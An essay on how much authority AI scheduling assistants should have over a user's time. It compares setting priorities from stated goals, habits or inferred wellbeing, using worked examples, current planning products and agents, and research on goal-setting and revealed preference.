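# How much authority a scheduling assistant should have over its user's time

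## How a scheduling assistant comes to set priorities

A scheduling assistant is software that ranks tasks, places them in a calendar, or accepts, moves and declines events for its user. Some are dedicated planning apps that connect to a calendar and a to-do list and fit tasks into the gaps. Others are general AI agents that can edit a calendar along with email, files and shopping accounts. Most people want to do more in a week than they have time for, so any program that fills their free hours has to weigh one use against another, and those weights act as the user's priorities even if the user never sees them.

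Deciding what a scheduling assistant should aim for, and how much it should do without asking, is harder than it looks because every stage of ordinary scheduling involves value judgements, even the stages that resemble bookkeeping.

### From a task list to a full calendar

A scheduling assistant first reads the calendar for fixed events and the task list for work that still needs a time. Morgen's *Best AI Personal Assistants for Planning Your Day in 2026* (2026), a comparison of ten planners by a company that sells one of them, lists the apps from which Morgen's own planner draws tasks, including Notion, Todoist and Microsoft To Do. The planner cannot schedule anything outside those apps. A report for a manager usually has an entry with a due date, but an empty evening usually has no entry, so the software treats it as time to fill.

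Collecting a user's preferences also settles which meetings the assistant may move. Clockwise, a calendar tool that ran until March 2026, left that decision to its users. According to its Chrome Web Store listing, *AI calendar management for a better workday*, users marked which meetings were flexible during set-up, before the software moved anything.

Each task then needs a duration. Sunsama, one of the planners in Morgen's comparison, has the user estimate every task before committing to the day. Morgen's own planner can pad estimates by 20%. With padding on, it fits eight hours and twenty minutes of estimated work into ten free hours and leaves the remaining tasks for later. Padding partly corrects for optimism, since tasks tend to overrun, but it also reflects a view about whether running late is worse than leaving out a task that would have fitted.

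The weighing is most visible in scoring. Motion, a planner for teams, places tasks by deadline and priority, according to Morgen. If a program scores each task by multiplying its importance by its urgency, a minor form due tomorrow can outrank a thesis chapter due in June, and another minor form can outrank it the next day. A task with no deadline may never come first. Someone has to decide how much urgency counts relative to importance, and in most software that person is a designer who has never met the user. SkedPal, a rule-based planner, leaves more of this decision to the user, who budgets time for zones such as deep work and administration and ranks priorities before the software fills the calendar. This makes set-up longer, and Morgen recommends SkedPal to people who enjoy that kind of set-up.

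After scoring the tasks, the assistant fits them into the gaps in the user's calendar. A simple program puts the highest-scoring task in the earliest gap that fits, then does the same for the next task on the list. A more elaborate one compares whole schedules and keeps the one with the highest total score. Either way, the time of day matters, because a task scheduled for nine in the morning has a better chance of getting done than one scheduled for five in the afternoon. Morgen lets users create a template of an ideal week, for instance with deep work before noon, and its planner fits matching tasks into it.

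Reclaim, a rival that books time for focused work and habits, makes one of these judgements a setting. According to Reclaim's *Notice for Clockwise users*, Proactive mode books deep work in advance, while Reactive mode leaves the calendar more open for meetings and adds focus time later if the user is at risk of running short. The setting determines whether colleagues have to plan meetings around the user's focused work or the user has to fit that work around meetings, so two people with the same tasks and deadlines get different weeks if they choose different modes.

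Schedules change during the week, so the last stage is replanning. For example, a client may ask to meet on Tuesday at two, the hour set aside for a run. Morgen notifies the user and offers to reschedule the displaced task with one click, while Reclaim and Motion move their own blocks automatically. The order in which activities are displaced matters, because if rest always yields to meetings and each day has its own meetings, rest can be postponed until the week is over. The user may have given rest a high weight at the scoring stage and still get none, because the replanning rule applied a different, unstated weight.

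### Ten free hours

An invented example shows how much depends on the weights. A doctoral student has ten free hours this week and three uses for them: writing the thesis, answering email, and rest. The assistant gives each use a weight *w* and has to choose hours *h* for each, adding up to ten, so as to make this sum as large as possible:

value = w(thesis) × √h(thesis) + w(email) × √h(email) + w(rest) × √h(rest)

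The square root represents diminishing returns. With a weight of 1, the first hour of an activity adds 1 unit of value, while the fourth adds about 0.27. This decline stops the assistant from giving all ten hours to a single activity.

To find the best split, the assistant should move minutes between activities, such as from email to the thesis, as long as each move raises the total. When no move helps, an extra minute is worth the same in every activity. That worth is proportional to *w*/√*h*, where *w* is the activity's weight and *h* is its hours, so √*h* must be proportional to *w*, and the hours must be proportional to the weight squared. An activity with three times the weight of another gets nine times the hours.

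The assistant could get the weights by asking the student what they want to spend time on. The answers are the student's stated goals. This student says the thesis matters three times as much as either of the other two, which gives weights of 3, 1 and 1.

Or the assistant could look at what the student has been doing. Economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference, on the assumption that choices show what a person wants. Suppose the student has recently spent a little over eight hours a week on email and under an hour each on writing and rest. If the assistant assumes that the student was already dividing the time as well as possible, it can work backwards through the formula to get weights of 1, 3 and 1. With those weights, its plan for next week repeats last week's division of time. Some research prototypes learn from habits by more elaborate methods.

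A third possibility is to aim at how well the student's life is going. The assistant cannot observe that directly, so it relies on inferred wellbeing, an estimate based on signals such as mood reports, sleep or workload. If the signals point to exhaustion, the assistant ranks rest equal to the thesis, at 2 each, and email below them, at 1.

| Where the weights come from | Weights (thesis, email, rest) | Thesis | Email | Rest |
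|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goals | 3, 1, 1 | 8.2 hours | 0.9 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Habits | 1, 3, 1 | 0.9 hours | 8.2 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Inferred wellbeing | 2, 1, 2 | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 4.4 hours |

Every row has the same tasks, free hours and procedure, but the thesis gets a full working day or less than an hour, depending on whose account of the student's priorities the software started from.

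The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much value a wrong guess loses. If the stated weights are right, the schedule that follows the student's habits delivers 64% of the best schedule's value. An even split, three hours and twenty minutes for each use, delivers 87%, so on these numbers an assistant with no information about the student would do better than one that had confidently inferred the wrong priorities. The wellbeing schedule delivers 90%, even though it cuts time on the thesis almost in half, because the last few hours of writing add little.

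Those percentages depend on the square root as much as on the student. If the designer had used a logarithm, hours would be proportional to the weights, and the stated goals would give 6, 2 and 2 hours. If every hour of an activity were equally valuable, the thesis would get all ten. The student would probably never learn which curve the software used, though the curve affects how the hours are divided about as much as the weights do.

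### What the assistant aims at, and how much it settles

Here, "target" means what the assistant tries to achieve for the user, whether that is stated goals, habits or wellbeing. "Authority" means how much the assistant's schedule determines what the user does. An assistant can have authority because it acts without approval or because the user rarely changes its proposals.

How ambitious an assistant's target is does not determine how much authority it has, or vice versa. An assistant with an ambitious target but hardly any authority might infer from a month of poor sleep data that its user is worn out, and only suggest an earlier night. Another might follow stated goals exactly and, without asking, decline lunch with an old friend because the thesis has a weight of 3. Objections to the first assistant are likely to be about its inference, and objections to the second about the declined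 lunch. Arguments about scheduling software go wrong when someone answers a complaint about the target with a point about authority, or the reverse.

Mistakes in setting priorities can do more harm when the assistant has more authority. If it offers an email-heavy week as a draft, a student who reads the draft can correct it in a minute. If it has already booked the week and colleagues have planned around it, the student loses several hours of writing time. A student who accepts the draft without reading it is in much the same position as one whose assistant booked the week without asking.

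That last case may be common. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, relayed a figure from the AI company Anthropic that users of its programming tool Claude Code approved 93% of the tool's permission requests. Anthropic connects the rate with approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, since users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were sensible. A calendar is also easier to read than a software command, so people might look harder at a proposed week. Still, an approval button does not guarantee that the user made the decision, so the definition of authority has to cover proposals as well as actions.

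### What current products decide alone

As of late 2026, dedicated planners differ mainly in their defaults, meaning what happens if the user does nothing. Morgen drafts a plan for one to seven days from priorities, estimates, due dates and free time, and shows a preview in which the user can move, resize or accept each block. Morgen says that nothing enters the calendar until the user accepts it, except buffers and travel time if the user has turned on automations for them. Trevor AI, a cheaper planner, also suggests slots for tasks. Even when an assistant only makes suggestions, it still makes many of the decisions, because it chooses which plan the user sees first.

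Reclaim and Motion change a user's calendar by default, without waiting for approval. A Reclaim user sets a weekly target for focus time, and the software decides when to book the hours and moves them when meetings arrive. Its Preview Mode holds changes until the user applies them. Motion gives its software more discretion, and Morgen recommends it to people who would rather not touch their calendar at all. Morgen competes with both products and described them from their websites, help pages and user reviews, without trying them. It has an interest in making them sound overbearing, but it concedes that anyone who wants an assistant that reshuffles everything without asking will get more from Reclaim or Motion than from Morgen.

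Software that moves its own blocks of focus time mostly affects one person. Accepting and declining invitations affects others too, and Microsoft has begun to automate that in Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. In a notice to administrators of that software, Microsoft described standing instructions that a user writes in ordinary language, such as one to accept every meeting with a manager when the calendar is free. Copilot acts on the user's own calendar, respects the working hours set there, and keeps a history of what it accepted, followed, declined and deleted, with an explanation for each action. The feature is on by default for people who have Copilot and whose employer allows agents. Because the user wrote the rule, the assistant's target is close to a stated goal, but a rule can stop making sense when circumstances change. An instruction to always accept was perhaps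 sensible in a quiet month, and Copilot will keep following it in a busy one until the user checks the history and notices.

General agents entered this market on 29 September 2026, when OpenAI introduced its dots, always-on agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own computer in the cloud. OpenAI first offered them to subscribers on its more expensive plans, then opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A user gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do alone, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI's help page *Getting started with your dot* adds that the user can review the work and pause the dot at any time.

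In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Jeff Reynar, who writes for the workplace software company this+that, examines OpenAI's launch material for these agents, called dots (Reynar, 2026). When the user is not working with it, a dot searches the connected apps, without being asked, for ways to help. For these searches, OpenAI gives it tools that can read but not change anything. One early tester's dot noticed an invoice that the tester had forgotten to send, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved.

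OpenAI limits a dot's authority most strictly when money is involved. Before a dot pays for something through ChatGPT's wallet feature, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, and authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. In OpenAI's examples, a dot also waits for approval before starting a refund request.

OpenAI treats time more loosely. If a meeting gets in the way of a workout, a dot with access to the user's health data can suggest another time, which leaves the choice with the user. OpenAI also says that a dot can spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and "help rearrange shifts", which could mean either suggesting a new rota or sending one round. ChatGPT has been able to update events in Apple's iCloud Calendar since 27 October. For plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other apps, the standard setting is "Allow low-risk actions", and OpenAI gives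 emailing a training plan to a running partner as an example of a sensitive action that still needs permission. By that standard, moving a meeting with other people seems sensitive and moving a private hour of reading seems low-risk, even though the private hour is where the user's own priorities are at stake. A permission system that sorts actions by the harm they might do to accounts and other people would not necessarily protect that hour.

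A dot's authority can also grow as people use it. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026), a review written within days of the product's launch, reports that the dot began with access only to its own computer and asked for more as tasks required it. The requests felt natural to Voorhees and made it comfortable to let the dot do more. One reviewer's first week is thin evidence, but each request came with a task that Voorhees wanted done, and granting access for such a task is a different decision from deciding how much of one's week to hand over.

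Meta's Muse, which came out three weeks before dots, works similarly. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) says that Muse "turns long-term goals into action plans" and learns from conversations, while each person decides how much access it gets. Muse can control a user's calendar on command, according to Albergotti's *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (2026) in Semafor. Muse can propose an action, but a separate system called Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that people can let Muse read without letting it write, and can limit a permission to one task, one service or a period of time. More sensitive actions need approval, while lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised go ahead. Meta's executives told Axios that they chose not to have Muse ask about everything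 because people who must approve every small action start approving by reflex. Purchases and outgoing emails are among the actions that can require explicit approval, and users can adjust how proactive Muse is, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop*.

Both companies specify how much authority their agents have, but are vague about what the agents should aim for. OpenAI says that dots "learn what matters to you", and Meta says that Muse reflects on what matters to people. Either phrase could mean that the agent remembers what the user said, watches what the user does, or forms its own view of what would be good for them. The student in the example would get a different weekly schedule under each reading. Priorities are easier to see in dedicated planners, if only because these ask for a weekly target or a ranking that the user can later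 change. A general agent that picks up priorities over months of conversation may well have more information about its user, but the user will have a harder time finding out why it put email ahead of the thesis.

### The end of Clockwise

Clockwise worked on scheduling software for nearly a decade before it closed on 27 March 2026, when its team left for the software company Salesforce. *Our Next Chapter*, its farewell announcement, lists over 8 million hours of Focus Time created, 23 million meetings moved and 40,000 organisations served. These totals show that people will let software rearrange their working days on a large scale. They don't show how people used the time, because an hour of Focus Time counts whether its owner spent it writing or answering email.

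The closure also showed how much of the arrangement depended on the software. Clockwise told customers that it would remove every Focus Time block it managed, stop moving flexible meetings, and delete their calendar preferences and Focus Time settings along with the rest of their data. The meetings stayed where they were, but someone whose mornings Clockwise had kept free for years would find them open to anyone with an invitation to send. Clockwise referred its customers to Reclaim, where they had to choose again between Proactive and Reactive, and so decide whether their own work or other people's meetings took priority.

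## The case for following the user's stated goals

On one view, a scheduling assistant should ask the user for all of its priorities, as Reclaim does for this one, and should follow the answers even if they conflict with the user's habits.

The main argument for this view is that a goal someone endorses after thinking about it reflects what matters to them better than a passing impulse does. The student from the earlier example has at least compared the thesis with the other things they could do this year, but has never weighed the urge to clear the inbox at nine in the morning against anything, however strong it may be.

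Instructions are also easy to check and correct. If the assistant declines a lunch because the student put the thesis first, the student can find that instruction and change it. For instance, lowering the thesis's weight from 3 to 2 would cut its share of the ten free hours from 8.2 to 6.7. If the assistant had inferred the priority from six months of clicks, the student might find nothing to edit.

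### Desires about desires

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of free will offers a reason to give considered goals more weight than impulses. As Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A person's will is the desire that produces action. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling addict, who wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, the addict lacks free will because the desire that moves her is not the one she wants to be moved by.

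The student is in a similar position, at much lower stakes, if they answer email all morning while wishing they had acted on their desire to write. Their calendar history would show the same eight hours of email if they were content to spend the week that way, so the assistant can learn which desire they hoped to act on only by asking.

Frankfurt writes, in a passage quoted in Pomona College's teaching notes, that a person can feel the lack of free will even when he acts on the desire he wants to act on, if he knows that this is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". A student who tells the assistant to keep email out of the mornings has helped bring what they do into line with what they want. If the assistant had guessed and hidden the inbox unasked, the same morning of writing would owe more to luck.

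The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire doesn't gain authority just by being about another desire. The student may want to want to write only because their supervisor would approve, and may never have thought about whether they agree. This objection seems right to me for calendars, because someone can type "finish thesis" into a box labelled "goals" without any reflection.

### What a plan settles

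Frankfurt's account of which desire should win doesn't explain why a decision made on Sunday should still count on Thursday. Michael Bratman addressed this question in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). People have limited time to deliberate and need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions, so they settle some questions early and reason from those decisions. For Bratman, an intention is a commitment of this kind, and it normally stands unless the person has a reason to reconsider it.

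Suppose the student decides on Sunday to write from six to eight on Thursday evening. The plan is partial, since the student still has to choose which section to draft and perhaps borrow a book. It also rules out other uses of that time, so when a friend suggests dinner at seven on Thursday, the student can look for another evening without weighing the thesis against the friendship again. An assistant can do much of this work by holding the slot, adding a reminder about the book and offering the friend Friday.

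On Bratman's account, a list of weights leaves out the user's plans, which are also part of what the user has decided. An assistant that recalculates the whole week whenever a task arrives may follow the student's weights perfectly and still discard the student's plans. But Bratman thinks people should sometimes reconsider their plans, because someone who never does is as badly off as someone who does so constantly, and planning to do something foolish doesn't make it sensible.

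### Making the best task look best

Someone with a goal and a plan may still check email before writing, because writing is unpleasant now and its reward won't come until June. In 2019 a team led by the cognitive scientist Falk Lieder published a method for dealing with this in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The software takes the user's goals as given and assigns points to each task so that a person who considers only the immediate reward, including the points, will pick the task that is best in the long run.

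The method comes from reward shaping, a technique for speeding up the training of AI systems by adding extra rewards. The formula is:

points = γ × V(s′) − V(s)

Here *s* is the situation before the task and *s′* is the situation after it. *V* is the total value the user can get from a situation by choosing as well as possible from then on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

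In an invented example with no discounting (γ = 1), the student can spend the evening drafting a section or clearing the inbox. Drafting feels like −3 but leads to later rewards worth 10, for a total of 7. Clearing the inbox feels like +1 but leads to later rewards worth only 2, for a total of 3. Drafting is the better choice, so V(s) is 7.

| Task | Immediate reward | Value still to come | Points | Immediate reward plus points |
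|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the section | −3 | 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 | 0 |
| Clear the inbox | 1 | 2 | 2 − 7 = −5 | −4 |

The inbox looks better than drafting by 4 without points, but adding points makes drafting look better by 4, which is its real advantage over the whole period (7 against 3). An app can add the same constant to every task's points to avoid showing negative numbers, since this doesn't change how the tasks rank.

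Subtracting V(s) stops people from earning points by going in circles, because they lose the points they gained by moving to a better situation when they move back. Simpler point systems lack this protection. Consul, Stojcheski and Lieder (2022), in *Leveraging AI for Effective To-Do List Gamification*, warn that the rule-of-thumb points in productivity tools such as Habitica can be counterproductive. Lieder's team showed how this can happen, using a game where players flew a plane between cities for profit. One rule of thumb gave a bonus for each flight towards the most profitable city but no penalty for flying away from it, which made a costly short cut look attractive. Players who saw no points had a median loss of 18.75 per round, and players who saw the rule-of-thumb points did no better. Players who saw correctly computed points had a median gain of 5.

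The team then tried the method on to-do lists. In one experiment, 111 people had ten days to complete five writing assignments, with a $20 bonus for finishing them all. About 85% of those with computed incentives finished, compared with 56% of those who saw no points or the same number of points for every task. Mike Oaksford, a psychologist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the difference was "quite impressive". Most of the difference came from getting people started. Of the participants who completed a first assignment, 95% completed the rest, with or without the points.

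Another experiment tested how people prioritised ten assignments. Five were for a project that paid $20, and five were for a project that paid $1 for about the same work. 11% of people with computed points worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of people without points and 42% of people whose points depended on a task's length. 42% of people with computed points finished the $20 project, compared with 35% of people without points, a difference that could be due to chance.

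These are good results for software that helps people act on a goal, but the researchers knew what each goal was worth because they were paying for it. A student has no such figure for a thesis or a friend's birthday. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (Stojcheski, Felso and Lieder, 2020) describes a version for everyday use in which the user has to supply a value and a deadline for each goal, a time estimate for each task, and the number of hours they want to work. Stojcheski and colleagues set the value of leisure themselves, to a small, arbitrary constant, and left measuring it to future work. So even a method built on the user's stated goals can depend on its designers' choice of how much rest is worth.

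*Optimal To-Do List Gamification for Long Term Planning* (Consul, Stojcheski and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to lists that nobody could finish. In its worked example, a user has goals worth 1,000, 500 and 5,000. The third is due in 50 units of time but needs 505. The software puts the tasks for the first two goals at the top. Once those are done, taking time off scores 10.11 and the best remaining task scores 7, so the user should stop. The goal the user valued most gets no time. This is useful advice if the deadline is real, but if the user typed in a rough guess, the software has dropped their most important goal because of it.

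### When people misjudge their own goals

Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2022) later tested what happens when users supply the numbers. In *A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, they assigned 259 people to three groups. Two groups used an app in which they entered their most important life goal, valued at least four other goals relative to it, and estimated how long everything would take. For one of these groups, the app then recommended working first on the goal whose next milestone earned the most points per hour, and for the other it recommended a goal at random. The third group named their most important goal for the week.

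People rated the computed suggestions as less useful and less interesting than the random ones. They were also less motivated to pursue them than the third group was to pursue its own goals (a median of 6.3 out of 10, against 8), and planned to spend less time on them in the coming week (a median of two hours, against eight). The comparison with the third group is a little unfair, since people may be fond of whatever they chose themselves, but that can't explain why the random suggestions were rated higher than the computed ones.

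Lieder and colleagues suspect that the time estimates outweighed the values, so that the app favoured small goals that people could finish quickly. The scale made this likely, because users rated goals from 1% to 100% and so could rate one goal at most 100 times as high as another. But a life's work might take 5,000 hours and tidying a desk two, a ratio of 2,500 to 1. If the app had simply divided value by hours, it would have ranked tidying the desk higher whatever the user entered. The app followed the goals that users stated, but the form gave them no way to express how much more one mattered than another.

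The time estimates were probably wrong too. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have overrun before, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students to predict when they would finish their honours theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 56. Even their average worst-case forecast, 49 days, was too short. Stojcheski and colleagues correct for the fallacy by multiplying users' estimates by 1.39, which would have raised the 34-day prediction to 47 days. Morgen's 20% padding would have raised it to 41.

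A supporter of following stated goals can accept a larger correction and still hold that view. How long a thesis takes is a question of fact, and the student has no special authority over it. The assistant can take the goal from the student and estimate the duration from records of how long the student's earlier chapters took.

Errors in the goals themselves are harder to correct. People may list goals they would like others to see, such as running before work, and their answers also depend on how someone asks. One study in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Rationality Enhancement Members Publications* found that a eulogy exercise led people towards life goals such as improving other people's lives and away from those such as owning expensive things. The exercise may have helped people find out what they cared about, or it may have led them to choose goals that sound good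 in a eulogy. An assistant that asked the same people for their goals on an ordinary workday might have got a different list.

People also leave out what they take for granted. Few would list lunch or phoning their mother as a goal, so an assistant that counts only stated goals could schedule over both. Many users may not want to spell out their wishes either. In *Imagining Future Digital Assistants at Work*, Khaokaew, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2022) met 40 workers every week for four weeks, reviewed the tasks each had just done, and asked how an imaginary assistant could have helped. The workers described one that could pick up instructions from context without always being told. Wishes about an imaginary assistant are weak evidence of how people would treat a real one, but they suggest that users would not answer a long questionnaire about their priorities.

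Software that writes users' goals for them could save them effort, but may also make them less likely to act on those goals. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) tested this with 470 people, who first wrote a reflection on their past year. Half then wrote three goals of their own, and the other half retyped, word for word, three goals that an AI model had drafted from their reflection. The AI's goals were more specific and easier to measure, and scored 4.7 out of 5 for quality against 3.7, but people felt much less ownership of them. Two weeks later, 73% of those who had written their own goals reported acting on at least two of them, compared with 47% of those with AI-written goals.

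Participants couldn't edit the AI's drafts, so the gap might be smaller with software that helps people word a goal they already have. Still, the experiment gives a practical reason for asking users for their goals, since a goal is only useful if the person acts on it, and people seem to act more on goals they wrote themselves, even badly worded ones. Chi and colleagues also found that the loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with little confidence in their abilities than for people with a lot. The less confident may also be the most likely to want an assistant's help.

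### Sunday's plan and Thursday's tiredness

Even a well-chosen goal can lose its appeal by the time the user has to act on it. Suppose a student plans on Sunday to write on Thursday evening, but on Thursday is tired and wants to watch television. Both wishes belong to the same person, so the assistant needs some reason to follow the earlier one.

One reason to follow the user's stated goals is that people give too much weight to whatever is immediate. Suppose a student plans on Sunday to work on a thesis on Thursday, and the session will take 6 units of effort and bring 10 units of later benefit. On Sunday both are in the future, and the session has a net value of 4. On Thursday the effort is immediate, and if the student now counts later benefits at half their value, the net value falls to -1, even though the student has learned nothing new. If the assistant cancels the session, it will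 cancel next Thursday's for the same reason, and the student will never write the thesis.

Now suppose that the student was up all night with a sick child, and that the burden of writing would be 12. The session's benefit is only 10, so it is a bad idea even by the standard the student used on Sunday, and they would have planned differently if they had known. Here the assistant should follow what the student wants on Thursday. But it may see the same thing in both cases, a student trying to move a block.

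The student's judgement on Sunday is biased too, because it is easy to promise an evening's work four days ahead, when they don't feel the tiredness. In later work on temptation, Bratman suggested that a plan has a stronger claim if the person would later be glad to have kept it and would regret having dropped it. The assistant can't observe this on Thursday, but it could ask on Friday, and after a couple of months the answers might show whether the student tends to stand by Sunday's judgement or Thursday's. The student isn't neutral on Friday either, because by then they have the finished pages and no longer have to write them.

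The conflict is milder when less time passes between setting a goal and acting on it. For *Optimal feedback improves behavioral focus during self-regulated computer-based work*, Wirzberger, Lado and colleagues (2024) built an application where the user sets a goal for a single computer session. It gives negative feedback when the user gets distracted and positive feedback when they return to the goal. Little is likely to change within a session, so the user has less reason to complain that the goal is out of date.

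For longer plans, regular review limits how long an old instruction can control the user's time. A rule for Copilot to accept every meeting with a manager could lapse after a month unless the user renews it. Daily review would be too often, because it would reopen questions the plan was supposed to settle. Weekly review seems about right for most tasks, though the student will again be making promises on a Sunday.

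Stating a goal as a range also gives the user some slack. If the student's goal is to write for six to eight hours a week and the assistant has booked eight, the student can skip Thursday's two hours and still meet it. But the student may come to treat six hours as the goal, and then the range gives no slack.

Finally, the assistant can keep Thursday's writing block as the default but let the student remove it with one click. This gives Sunday's plan some weight without forcing it on someone who is ill or exhausted. It also lets the student drop the block on any passing impulse, and trials of self-imposed limits offer evidence on how much friction is worth adding. When the student clicks, the assistant could at least ask whether something has changed since Sunday, and bring up the answers at the next review. If the student has skipped four Thursdays in a row by then, they may need more help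 keeping to the plan, or they may no longer want to pursue their stated goal.

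## The case for following the user's habits

If a student lists a thesis as a goal but skips four Thursday writing sessions in a row, the skipped sessions may be better information for the assistant than the stated goal. On the view that an assistant should follow its user's habits, it should stop booking those sessions and plan around what the student does instead.

Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s and 1940s made revealed preference a standard tool for studying what consumers buy. Following a user's habits also treats behaviour as evidence of what people want, but it rests on the further assumption that an assistant ought to give them more of whatever their behaviour shows they want, and most of the objections are to that assumption.

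Users' behaviour gives a scheduling assistant plenty to learn from at no extra effort to them, because they accept invitations, move blocks and ignore reminders anyway. Asking them what they want is harder. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2007) write in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests* that users are reluctant to spell out their wishes unless the process is simple and they expect to benefit, or unless someone makes them answer.

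Behaviour also reflects trade-offs that few people could describe. Berry and colleagues interviewed managers, administrators and researchers, who said they considered a meeting's importance, its urgency, their relationship to the host, and how often it had already moved, among other things. How much each factor counted varied considerably from person to person. Hardly anyone could say how many postponements outweigh a senior host, but people make that judgement whenever they answer an invitation. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) criticises revealed preference but agrees that stated preferences can't simply replace behaviour, because people often know what they prefer without knowing how they arrived at it.

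Choosing how to spend time also means giving something up, which stating a goal does not require. The student's eight hours of email might include long replies to undergraduates they teach. If the student cares about those undergraduates but forgot to list helping them as a goal, the habit reflects the student's priorities more accurately than the list does.

### The inner rational agent

Following habits also seems to spare the designer from deciding which of a person's wishes are the real ones. Anyone who wants to correct the student's habits has to say which of the student's choices were mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that behavioural economists have no good way to do this.

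Infante and colleagues criticize a method they call preference purification, in which an economist treats inconsistencies in someone's choices as errors and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. They think this assumes that each person contains an "inner rational agent", a perfectly consistent chooser that can't get what it wants because ordinary psychology interferes. They know of no psychological theory that explains how such an agent would work.

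Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked workers to choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked more unhealthy snacks than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same time of day. The hour of choosing seems a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so the difference looks irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice is the mistake. Similarly, a student who plans the week on Friday afternoon may leave less time for writing than one who plans it on Sunday morning, and the difference alone doesn't show which plan is better.

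Even a fully rational person might not have one answer, though a supporter of purification would say otherwise. Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria customer, Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner with Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, reasoning power and self-control. He knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still find nothing that settles how much enjoyment is worth how much health. In that case he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does, and removing Joe's errors hasn't uncovered a hidden preference.

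Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one supplier more than another charges for the same energy. Calendars have similar mistakes, and an assistant doesn't need a theory of the student's true self to fix a double booking or to notice that the student has left twenty minutes for a forty-minute journey.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in 2016 to critics of his account of welfare that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge afterward. Her own attitudes count against the binges, so an observer can call them mistakes without assuming that a flawless reasoner lives inside her. This seems right for some calendars. If the student plans to write, answers email instead, and regrets it every Friday, these facts together give the assistant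 evidence that answering email was a mistake. But the reply has less force if the student is sometimes sorry and sometimes relieved, because those attitudes conflict.

Sugden would instead stop asking what people would prefer if they were rational, and give them more to choose from. *The Community of Advantage* (2018) proposes a standard of opportunity, under which "more opportunity for that person is better than less" (quoted in Godden's review, *“The Community of Advantage” by Robert Sugden*). Sugden's *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* defends the claim that opportunity comes before welfare in judging what is good for people. *Taking psychology seriously*, a reply to the book by writers who draw on self-determination theory, calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little from psychology.

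By Sugden's standard, an assistant would do well to keep meetings easy to move and leave some evenings empty, since an empty evening is an opportunity. This is a good reason to distrust a designer who claims to know what the student really wants, but not a reason to copy last week's schedule. If Joe's choice depends on the layout of the counter, software that records his choices where cake is at the front will infer that he prefers cake, and will be wrong about him in a cafeteria with a different layout. The argument against purified preferences therefore also weakens the case for using revealed preference as a target, because if it is right, choices don't always reflect a stable preference.

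### Calendars that learned from their users

Researchers have built calendars that learn from behaviour since the early 1990s. Tom Mitchell and colleagues described one of the first, the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), in *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (1994). When a user entered a meeting, CAP suggested its duration, location, day and time. The user accepted or changed each suggestion, and CAP learned from the finished entry.

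CAP learned decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. The learning program picks the question that best separates past appointments, such as half-hour meetings from hour-long ones, then splits each group again with another question. One branch might test whether the other person is a student and then whether the meeting is weekly, and end at "thirty minutes, in the office". CAP turned the branches into rules that people could read, and learned several thousand of them over about five years of use, totaled across users.

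CAP's predictions got worse when the university's semester changed, because many of the previous term's patterns no longer applied. It only filled in the details of meetings that people had already decided to hold, so it learned where a professor liked to see students but never had to judge whether seeing them was a better use of the hour than writing. A secretary used CAP to manage one faculty member's calendar, so some of the choices it learned from were hers rather than the faculty member's.

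Oh and Smith (2005), in *Calendar Assistants That Learn Preferences*, based a calendar agent explicitly on Samuelson's theory. Their agent treated scheduling decisions as votes for or against times of day. When a user proposed a time for a meeting, that time gained a vote worth

vote = 1 − share of the calendar already full

If a user proposed four o'clock, that would count as a full vote for that time in an empty calendar but only 0.2 of a vote in one that was 80% full, because the user might have preferred ten o'clock and found it taken. Refusing a free slot counted as a full vote against it. The agent also took account of who had called a meeting, since Oh and Smith assumed that people show their preferences more truthfully when negotiating with lower-ranked colleagues than with their bosses.

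In a simulation of a four-person organisation, schedules based on the learned preferences scored within 0.04 of schedules based on the true ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a good result, but Oh and Smith gave the simulated users fixed preferences for the agent to find, and Joe may not have any. Oh and Smith's discounts are sensible corrections, but they still had to decide which choices counted as real ones, even for a calendar built on revealed preference.

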